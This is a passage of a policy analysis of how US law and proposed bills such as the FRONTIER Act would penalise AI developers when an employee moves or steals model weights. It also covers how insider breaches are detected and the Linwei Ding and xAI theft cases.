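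The size of that fine would be very uncertain because there would be no sale to value. If BIS used a training cost of $200 million, roughly RAND's figure for Gemini Ultra, the maximum would be $400 million. If it decided that a theft has no transaction value, the maximum would be $374,474. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, has told Congress that companies too often treat the agency's penalties as a cost of doing business. According to Alvarez & Marsal, he wants the fixed sum brought closer to the $1.2 million maximum for arms exports. Either fixed sum would be trivial for Anthropic, which investors valued at more than $900 billion.

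Lutnick's withdrawal of the letter removed even this protection. The Biden administration had put model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Restrictions on certain countries, buyers and military uses remain. So an engineer who took weights to a blacklisted Chinese company could still cause an export violation, but copying them to a server in Ireland probably would not.

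### False statements to customers, agencies and investors

Whether the other available laws apply depends largely on what a developer has said about its security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) reports that the agency considers this power sufficient for AI without new rules. If the developer in Version A had told customers that no employee could move its weights alone, the engineer's transfer would show the claim was false.

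However, a statement is deceptive only if it is likely to matter to customers, and people choosing a chatbot may not care who can copy the model. The FTC could instead call the weak security unfair, but it would have to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. Nobody was injured in Version A, and the most likely victims of a stolen model may not be the developer's customers.

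The bigger weakness is that a first breach usually brings no fine. The FTC obtains an order against the company, which then risks fines if it breaks the order. Frantz Ward lists payments of $193,000 by DoNotPay, which sold an AI legal service, and $17 million by the finance app Cleo AI, but both paid to settle claims about products sold to consumers.

An FTC order can serve some of the functions of a licence. The agency's data security orders commonly last 20 years and require a security programme with regular outside assessments. Such an order would subject a developer to binding conditions and a form of inspection, but only after the FTC had acted against it for an earlier violation.

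The False Claims Act applies to companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. A developer would be at risk if it sold its model to a federal agency under a contract that required two people to approve any transfer of weights, then billed the agency knowing it had no such control. It could owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees have a reason to expose the fraud because they can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. The defence contractors that wrongly certified that they used multifactor authentication were exposed to this kind of claim.

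In Version A, the main obstacle would be proving that the developer knew of the lapse. The act treats reckless disregard as knowledge, but a developer that monitored its systems and missed one transfer was probably not reckless. The case against it would be stronger if it found the breach on day 40, left the limit off and kept sending invoices. The act would not help if the developer has no government contract, or if the contract protects the government's data but not the developer's weights. An agency that received a working service may also struggle to show that it lost money.

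Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security over a public statement about the company's security, alleging that internal presentations described much weaker practices. In 2024 a court allowed the fraud claims based on that statement to go ahead, but the SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

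Yahoo had to pay the SEC $35 million for failing to tell investors about data breaches. Settling shareholder suits brought the total cost to more than $140 million.

A developer that said nothing specific about its weights would be hard to penalise under these rules. Staying silent after a serious incident is riskier for a listed company, because a 2023 SEC rule requires it to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. The theft in Version B could easily be material, even though California's frontier AI law would not require a report until someone was hurt. The incident in Version A probably would not be, because nothing leaked.

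A private developer does not have to make these regular disclosures. It is still barred from lying to the investors who buy its shares, but it publishes much less that the SEC could check. By June 2026 Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public.

### Can an agency impose the fine itself?

Congress could close these gaps with a new penalty for poor security, but the Constitution limits who can impose it. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law". In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose fines for securities fraud through in-house hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court gave most weight to the remedy, because a fine punishes the wrongdoer and traditionally only courts with juries imposed such remedies. The Court also noted that securities fraud is closely related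 to the old common-law claim of fraud. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could call more than 200 statutes into question.

The Court's next case on the subject arose from a security lapse. Until 2019, AT&T and Verizon sold their customers' location data through intermediaries to companies that offered services such as roadside assistance. One of the buyers ran a tracking service for law enforcement officers, who were supposed to upload a warrant or similar document. A Missouri sheriff reportedly got people's locations by uploading irrelevant papers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found the carriers had not taken reasonable steps to keep the data confidential. It set penalties of about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. Both carriers paid and then argued that they should have had a jury.

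The U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the FCC in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* on June 4, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the carriers had never been obliged to pay. The FCC cannot seize a company's assets to collect such a penalty, charge interest on it or hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. If the company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury then hears the whole case from the beginning. The SEC in *Jarkesy*, by contrast, could have taken the money from a person's wages without a jury deciding whether he had broken the law. Justice Thomas accepted the majority's view of the Seventh Amendment but would have returned the carriers' money because they had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

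A regulator for AI security could work in the same way. It could investigate Version A, decide that the developer had broken a rule and set a penalty. If the developer refused to pay, the regulator would need the Justice Department to take the case and a jury to agree. The Congressional Research Service report cites a count of at least eleven other federal statutes with similar procedures. It adds that Congress could instead let an agency bring its own lawsuits, so that enforcement would not depend on the Justice Department's priorities.

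The decision does not settle whether BIS can impose export fines itself. The export act provides for a hearing before the agency and, unlike the FCC's statute, its civil penalty provision does not provide for a jury trial afterwards. BIS could argue that no jury is required because of the exception for "public rights", which has historically included foreign commerce. That argument is strong when a company ships chips to China, but weaker when an engineer in California opens a file on a colleague's server, which is foreign commerce only because a regulation deems it an export.

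The problem doesn't arise for penalties under the state AI laws, because the Seventh Amendment doesn't apply to state proceedings. It also doesn't usually arise under the laws described above, because the FTC and the Justice Department usually have to go to court to obtain fines.

Developers might be less willing than telephone companies to pay a fine before a jury trial. The carriers told the Supreme Court that no company wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator", but an AI developer has no principal regulator. If an agency orders a developer to pay $10 million, and the developer sees a 40 per cent chance that the Justice Department will sue in time and win the full amount, waiting costs it $4 million on average, plus legal fees. A licensed company would save the same amount by waiting, but it would also have to consider how refusing to pay might affect its next inspection.

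## What penalties for AI security have been proposed in the US Congress?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would put frontier developers under a federal regulator, but none had passed. The bill with the most detailed penalties is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with sponsors from both parties, and the House sent it to two committees. The main Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, announced a revision in November, but the committees still have the July version. That version would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department to write rules for developers and receive their incident reports.

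### Who would be covered

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Follow a published frontier AI framework, hire an auditor every year and register |
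| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in that period | Hire a licensed verifier |

Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act could penalise a start-up with $400 million in revenue for concealing an incident, because the lowest tier has no revenue test and the penalties apply to every tier. However, a lab that had spent $5 billion but had almost no revenue would not need a framework, so it would have made no enforceable promise about its weights.

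The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is odd, because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider gains in efficiency. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the thresholds should fall.

### Minimum standards and outside checks

A large developer's framework would have to explain how the developer secures "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Nonpublic" clearly covers the weights of models that people use through a website, while California's term "unreleased" may not. The clause doesn't mention insiders, but it covers the engineer in Version A because nobody authorised her to transfer the weights.

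Under California law, developers decide how much to promise in their frameworks, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. These could include a rule that two people must approve any transfer of weights. The drafting is weak, because the Act would penalize violations of section 4, but the minimum requirements come from section 3. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming" to those requirements, but section 4 doesn't mention them, which a developer sued over an inadequate framework would point out.

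The annual auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its framework. A very large developer would also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework was good enough. In Version A, the auditor would check that the limit on outgoing data was on, while the verifier would ask why one engineer could turn it off. The verifier would see unredacted records and report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

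The verifier's standard is poorly suited to security. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with weaker protection than a less useful one. After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do in response, but no clause clearly requires it to follow the verifier's recommendations. The developer could owe a penalty for missing the deadline or misrepresenting its response.

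The list of verification duties that carry a penalty also seems to contain a mistake. It includes a subsection that gives developers no duties and omits the next one, which requires them to keep assessment records for five years. A developer that destroyed those records might therefore owe no penalty under this part of the bill.

### Theft without proof of harm

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights. Unlike SB 53, it does not require that anyone be hurt. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened. In Version B, the 72 hours would start when the company had good reason to think the engineer had taken the weights.

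Version A is less clear. The engineer already had access, and moving a file to an unapproved server may not be "exfiltration" if the server belonged to the company. The move would become an incident if a colleague without permission opened the copy. The framework clause covers any unauthorised *transfer*, but the incident definition omits that word, so the engineer could break the framework without causing a reportable incident.

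This definition allows early warnings but sets no minimum level of seriousness. If an employee opened the weights of an outdated frontier model without permission, the developer would have to report it to the federal government within three days, and the Under Secretary would have to review the report.

The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to issue subpoenas or send inspectors, so tips from employees would matter. ARI, a campaign group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. This is slightly too strong, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But a breach like Version A might not qualify as one, and the bill does not protect the job of a colleague who reports it.

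### What a violation would cost

A developer that violated its framework, skipped an audit or reported an incident late could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day the violation continued would count as a separate violation. The same maximum would apply to most breaches of the verification rules. The penalty for failing to register would be a fixed $10,000 a day.

The government would have to sue to collect any of these sums, which avoids the dispute over agencies that impose fines themselves. The US Attorney General or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive incident reports could bring the case. If both sued over the same violation, the court would pause the state's case.

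Suppose the developer in Version A had promised in its framework to keep weights on approved servers. The copy was on an unapproved server for 40 days, so the maximum penalty would be $40 million. In California, it would be $3 million even if the attorney general counted three violations. Unlike the NRC's daily penalties, the proposed daily penalties would run from the first day, even if only the engineer knew. Auditing a day earlier could save the company up to $1 million. A careful company with a secretive employee could face the same maximum as a careless one.

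These maximums would be the same whether or not a violation was deliberate, repeated or self-reported. The bill also doesn't require judges to consider severity, the only factor listed in SB 53. A judge could still impose a smaller penalty on a developer that found and reported its own breach, but the developer couldn't rely on that.

For thefts, the daily penalty for late reporting partly makes up for the missing discount. Suppose a theft exposes the developer to $40 million in penalties for breaking its framework. If the government found out 360 days after the reporting deadline, late reporting could add $360 million, bringing the total to $400 million. A developer that considered only its average cost would then report if it thought the chance of being caught was at least 10 per cent. The similar calculation for California gave 50 per cent.

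### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who wilfully violated one could also face up to ten years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million.

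No federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on this ground in any other way. If Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic had been based on an imminent catastrophic risk, Anthropic could have asked a court to block it under this clause. Lutnick might have replied that he was acting on a lesser danger.

An emergency order would do little about a theft that had already happened, because it binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not a thief working alone.

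### A corrective plan before a fine

The graded penalties that Mitch and colleagues at RAND sketched belong to SAFE-AI, a security regulator that they designed in 2025 after comparing seven existing regimes. It would usually fine a developer only for failing to carry out a corrective plan, on this illustrative scale:

| Severity | Example | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Documentation gaps or late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 |
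| Significant | Repeated failure to put core controls in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failure, wilful negligence or compromise of sensitive systems | From $10 million, plus a daily amount such as $5 million |

A developer whose critical violation lasted 31 days would owe $160 million ($10 million for the first day plus $5 million for each of the next 30). The FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum for the same period is $31 million.

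RAND's scheme would also cap the total penalty, for instance at 2 per cent of the developer's revenue, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no cap. At 2 per cent, only a developer with at least $8 billion in revenue would pay the full $160 million. A developer with $500 million in revenue would reach its $10 million cap on the first day, and further delay would not increase the penalty. The cap protects smaller companies from ruin, but it also removes the daily pressure on them to fix the problem.

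Starting with a plan encourages a developer to be candid with its regulator, and it directs money towards repairs. But it does little about weights that a thief already has, and a developer could expect no penalty for its first deliberate breach. One compromise would be to start with a plan only if the weights never left the developer's control.

SAFE-AI would also need a staff of government experts, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies mostly on auditors and verifiers that developers choose and pay. The FRONTIER Act bars an annual auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and from accepting payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

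### Licences, government testers and shutdown powers

Earlier Senate bills relied more on approval before release. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Mitt Romney and other senators introduced in December 2024, would have set up a Commerce Department office to review frontier models and set cybersecurity standards for their developers. It expired with that Congress a few weeks later. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring the release of advanced systems until their developers took part in an Energy Department testing programme. The penalty would have been at least $1 million a day, so a judge could not have set a lower one for a developer that reported its own violation.

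The newer proposals go further than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate the House's SAFE AI Act (unrelated to RAND's SAFE-AI) as the toughest. One of its sponsors promises "civil penalties for violations" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Act would also let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a disabled control sooner than an annual auditor would. But most of the measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim considers a very long wait.

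Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The threat of losing permission could matter more than a fine, as it does at a nuclear plant, though a rule about release would have less effect on a model that the developer uses only internally. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to promptly report failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. If a limit on outgoing data counted as a critical safeguard, Version A would be reportable.

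The AI Kill Switch Act proposes the highest daily fines. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts them at up to $2 million, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, but that wouldn't let them shut down a copy running on a thief's computers.

Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in how Congress regulates it, has drafted its own bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, with regular reviews by outside evaluators. Under the framework on which Anthropic based the draft, the rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The Commerce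 Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. This would protect developers from a repeat of June's sudden shutdown, but it could delay action in an emergency.

| Proposal | Main check on dangerous models | Would stronger state laws survive? | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Not on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | In two House committees |
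| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Outside verifiers and a power to block models | Yes | Announced, without Obernolte's support |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and safety standards | Yes | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | Yes | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders by the Homeland Security Department | Lieu opposes a federal ceiling | In a House committee |
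| Anthropic's draft | Court order | Not all of them | Private draft shared with members of Congress |

### The fight over state law

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. Rep. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. California could argue that obligations in force since January 2026 are not "new", or that a duty to *follow* a framework is not about disclosure.

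The bill also gives no later start date for the override, so the override would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, while the federal duty to follow a framework would begin a year later. If the engineer in Version A moved the weights during that year, her employer might face no penalty under either system.

Obernolte said the bill would provide "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would find one incident form easier than four. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses, but this argument is weak here because few small businesses train models with 10^26 operations. CCIA has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion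 through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general.

Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year federal override of state AI laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit comes from an earlier draft, and the override in the July bill has no end date. Fiefia does think the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is roughly the bill's subject. The bill is also stricter on stolen weights than the state laws it would displace, because it imposes daily penalties and does not require an injury. However, states still could not set stricter reporting or audit requirements.

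Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, but it may be hard to decide which laws are weaker. For example, New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is higher than the federal maximum for a two-day breach but lower than the federal maximum for a week-long one.

### Prospects

President Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing". In September, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with him that included internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

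Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would also need four Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would require the votes of eleven Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

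The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks weight security could attract that much support even if a broad safety bill could not. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he says that nobody in Congress likes the possibility that China is stealing American models, and he suggests a law requiring companies to fix the problem before they train more powerful models. For a developer racing its rivals, a halt in training could cost more than any of the daily fines.

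## How would a deliberate insider violation be detected?

Before a deliberate violation by an insider can lead to a fine, the company usually has to discover what its employee did, and then an authority that can seek a penalty has to learn of it too. Controls that help the company detect the violation do little to alert the authority, because the records they create stay inside the company.

### The evidence that each control leaves

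An access log records which account opened, copied or moved a file, and when. It is good evidence only if the people it covers cannot edit it, so companies keep central copies that ordinary engineers cannot change. In Version A, the log would show when the engineer moved the weights and which account she used, but not why she did it.

Requiring a second person to approve access to model weights provides some evidence of why an insider sought it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which anyone who needs access must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission then expires automatically. Each request creates a record of who asked, the reason they gave and who approved it. Access without a matching approval is immediately suspicious, and giving a false reason is evidence of intent.

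Limiting how fast data can leave a company's systems gives the company more time to detect a theft. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, copying them out would take about 2.3 days at ten megabytes per second, or 23 days at one megabyte per second, and an unusually long transfer can set off an alarm. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025 and hoped to tighten them until it would be very difficult for a thief to finish before being detected. To set up the limits, the company also had to work out how data was leaving its systems.

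In Version A the engineer switched the limit off, so the best evidence might be the change to the setting. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code, and a digital signature that ties each change to an account. But a disabled limit is not always a violation. Anthropic's plans for later work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so an investigator would first need to check whether anyone had authorised this one.

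Behaviour monitoring looks for unusual or inconsistent activity. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, Google's security team received an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. Such an inconsistency may have an innocent explanation.

An alarm from a decoy file deserves more attention than an odd login, because nobody needs to open the decoy for work. In October 2024, Anthropic announced plans to put fake model weights on its systems as decoys (Anthropic, 2026). They would probably not have caught the engineer in Version A, who needed the real weights for her experiment.

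A company can detect theft by reviewing a departing employee's recent transfers, especially if it does so before the last day of work. This review could expose the theft in Version B, but not the breach in Version A, where the engineer isn't leaving. Many companies ask departing staff to sign a statement that they have returned everything. This doesn't detect theft, but a false statement helps to prove intent later.

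Colleagues may notice warning signs that logs don't capture, such as a second job or a remark about a shortcut around security rules. Anthropic's 2024 plans included a programme to encourage staff to report such risks.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose 3,000 people have access to a developer's sensitive systems and three of them deliberately break the security rules in a given year. An alarm catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

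- true alarms: 3 × 0.9 = 2.7
- false alarms: 2,997 × 0.01 ≈ 30.

Only 2.7 of about 33 alarms, or 8 per cent, are real. The company investigates roughly eleven innocent people for every violator it finds, and it still misses a violator about once every three years. An alarm this accurate is worth having as a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't justify suspending anyone.

The number of false alarms depends on the period as much as the percentage. If the alarm wrongly flags 1 per cent of staff each *day*, it produces about 11,000 false alarms a year, and the security team will soon stop reading them carefully.

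A second test helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate and an alarm required failing both tests, about 2.4 true alarms and 0.3 false ones would remain each year, so nearly nine in ten would be real. However, the company would miss 0.57 violators a year instead of 0.3. In practice the errors are often related. An engineer with a deadline may work at night and move unusually large files, and so fail both tests without doing anything wrong.

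The company can also give fewer people access. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require the ability to read its full weights, so developers can give researchers tools that run the model without letting them copy it. Cutting the number of people with access from 3,000 to 300 would reduce false alarms from about thirty a year to about three. If the number of violators fell in proportion, 8 per cent of alarms would still be real, but the company would find it easier to treat innocent people fairly because it would flag fewer of them.

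These numbers are a reason to investigate in stages. Investigators can start by checking company records and asking whether a manager had approved the transfer, which would clear many people without anyone reading their messages. Searching a personal phone should require much stronger evidence. Staff who expect an intrusive search after every false alarm may also avoid legitimate work that looks unusual, or stop reporting their own mistakes.

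### What developers promise about their own staff

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had added more than 100 security controls and that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks. The standard behind these controls, ASL-3, is meant to protect model weights against most attackers. It covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" or state-compromised ones.

"Sophisticated" describes anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them, regardless of skill. The engineer in Versions A and B would therefore fall outside the standard. RAND's similarly named SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders.

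Anthropic widened the exclusion on May 14, 2025, in what it called a minor revision. The previous version had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The two-person rule still applies to privileged staff, but Anthropic did not promise that its controls would stop them. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the company meets even the standard as written.

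Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further. Under them, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would apply to everyone up to the chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

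Anthropic plans to expand its monitoring. By January 1, 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders", both human and AI. AI reviewers could greatly reduce the work of sorting through false alarms. They could also examine every employee's work more closely than a human security team could, which makes limits on what they may read more important.

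This target is a public goal rather than a firm commitment, and according to the policy, Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Missing the target would therefore not necessarily violate the framework that California can enforce.

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li lists background checks, security training with a test at the end, encrypted devices and a dedicated security team. The list is not complete, but it doesn't mention two-person approval. It also comes from a trade secrets lawsuit, in which xAI had to show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its information, so the company had every reason to present its security favourably.

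### How Google found out about Linwei Ding

Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centres. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of the chips into a supercomputer.

Google first noticed a problem when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. On December 8, he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about his earlier uploads or his links to two Chinese companies.

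He resigned on December 26. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. The Wire China reports that the information came from a tip. Google then cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads, 587 days after the first one. Investigators also checked camera footage and discovered that his badge records had placed him at the office on three days when he was in China.

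The evidence had been in Google's records for more than a year and a half, but nobody had looked for it. The first investigation also stopped too early. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer after he had signed the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned. A full search on December 8 of his past transfers might have prevented that download.

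After former Google engineer Linwei Ding stole AI trade secrets, Google "quickly referred the case to law enforcement", according to its spokesperson's statement in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024. A judge has since thrown out his economic espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports, but his convictions for stealing trade secrets stand, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

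### How xAI found out about Xuechen Li

Li was among xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped build its model, Grok. The company alleges that he copied confidential material from his work laptop to his own storage on July 25, 2025. He resigned on July 28, after accepting a job at OpenAI that was due to start on August 19. On his last day, August 1, he certified in writing that he had returned all company documents. xAI says it relied on this certification and let him leave without investigating further.

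Staff found the transfer on August 11 during a routine review of security software logs, although xAI says Li had tried to hide it. This was 17 days after the copying and ten days after Li left. xAI says that in meetings later that week, with his lawyer present, he admitted taking the files. The first complaint described the material only as "cutting-edge AI technologies". xAI later alleged that it included Grok's entire source code, according to *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a note by the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

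xAI detected its case in 17 days through a routine review, while Google took 587 days and needed a tip. These are single cases, and one rests on the company's own account, so they don't show that xAI had better security. They do suggest that regular reviews are worth the effort, and that xAI should have done one before August 1. After Li left, the company needed his consent to search his personal devices and accounts, and it says he withheld the password to the most important one.

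Both men are accused of taking documents or code. A limit on outgoing data is much less likely to catch those than a copy of a frontier model's weights.

### How would an authority find out?

In both cases, outsiders learned of the theft because the company told them. Google wanted the police to act, and xAI wanted its files back. The developer in Version A has no such motive, because it still has its weights and telling an authority would most likely lead to a penalty against it.

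Mitch and colleagues propose incident reports, quarterly risk reports, audits, inspections, government penetration tests and whistleblower protections, rather than leaving detection to the company. Only some of these measures apply to AI developers today.

| Source of information | What exists in December 2026 | Would it reveal Version A? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | California requires one for stolen weights only after death or injury; signatories of the EU's Code report serious breaches | Probably not, because nothing leaked |
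| Audits | Some developers hire auditors; Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 | Only if the auditor finds the transfer and an authority sees the result |
| Penetration tests | Developers hire their own testers; the state AI laws provide for no government tests | No, but a test could reveal the weakness behind it |
| Whistleblowers | California protects some employees of frontier developers | Yes, if somebody who knows comes forward |

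An audit may miss a single breach. If an unapproved copy of the weights existed for 40 days, an inspector who visited on one random day of the year and checked only where the weights were that day would have an 11 per cent chance (40 in 365) of finding it. Searching old records is better, but an auditor who samples 50 of 1,000 transfers has only a 5 per cent chance of picking the unapproved one. Comparing every transfer with a list of approved servers would find it, if the company keeps its logs longer than the gap between audits.

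In a penetration test, friendly experts attack a company's systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic's 2024 plans included tests that simulate a malicious insider. Such a test could show that an engineer acting alone can switch off the limit, but it isn't designed to detect that an engineer switched it off last month. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could offer developers its own penetration tests on a voluntary basis. These would improve security but would not necessarily give a regulator evidence for a penalty.

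That leaves the people who know about the violation, who in Version A are the engineer, the audit team, the security staff who restored the limit, and perhaps a manager and a lawyer. A security analyst who believed that the transfer violated the company's framework could tell California's attorney general, and the state's whistleblower law should protect her. But she might not report it, because her employer found and fixed the problem, nobody was hurt, and she may like the engineer.

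Internal channels make it easier for staff to raise concerns within the company. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, giving staff more channels and letting them ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could help a developer discover a deliberate violation by an insider earlier, but a regulator would hear of it only if someone then reported it outside the company.

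Stronger monitoring could discourage whistleblowing. In the logs, an employee collecting documents for the attorney general may look much like one collecting them for a competitor. If the same security team investigates both, potential whistleblowers have good reason to worry that an alarm will identify them. A developer could reduce this risk by letting staff report without copying anything and by barring investigators from using security logs to trace a complaint.

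The chance that an authority learns of a breach like Version A is roughly the chance that the company finds it multiplied by the chance that somebody then discloses it. If the company finds 60 per cent of such breaches and somebody discloses one in ten of those, the authority learns of 6 per cent. If better monitoring raised the company's detection rate to 90 per cent, the authority would still learn of only 9 per cent. Both 6 and 9 per cent are far below the 37.5 per cent at which the sanctions office's discount, in the earlier example, made it cheaper for a company to report its own violation than to stay silent.

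## When does an employee's deliberate violation count against the company?

An authority that learns of a deliberate violation must still decide whether to penalise the company. It can treat the employee's act as the company's own, which lawyers call attribution. It can also penalise the company for its own failings, such as letting one person switch off a control unnoticed. Both approaches could work in Version A, where the engineer takes a shortcut. In Version B, where she steals the weights for a competitor, the company's own failings matter more.

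### The general rule

In the *Thompson Memo* (Thompson, 2003), the Justice Department told prosecutors that a company can be liable for an employee's crime if she acted within the scope of her duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Civil courts use a similar rule. The Ninth Circuit's *4.2 Liability of Corporations*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, says a company is responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their authority.

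Some courts consider an employee's motive when deciding whether she acted within the scope of her employment. According to *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a law review survey, these courts ask whether the act was of a kind she was authorised to perform, whether it happened roughly when and where she was supposed to work, and whether she meant at least partly to serve her employer. Serving the employer doesn't have to be her main motive. A salesman who bribes a customer to earn a bonus also wins the company a sale, so the company can be liable for the bribe.

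Version A probably meets this test. Running experiments is the engineer's job, and finishing one sooner helped the company as well as her. The company's rule against the transfer is a weak defence, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility for almost any deliberate violation by writing a rule against it.

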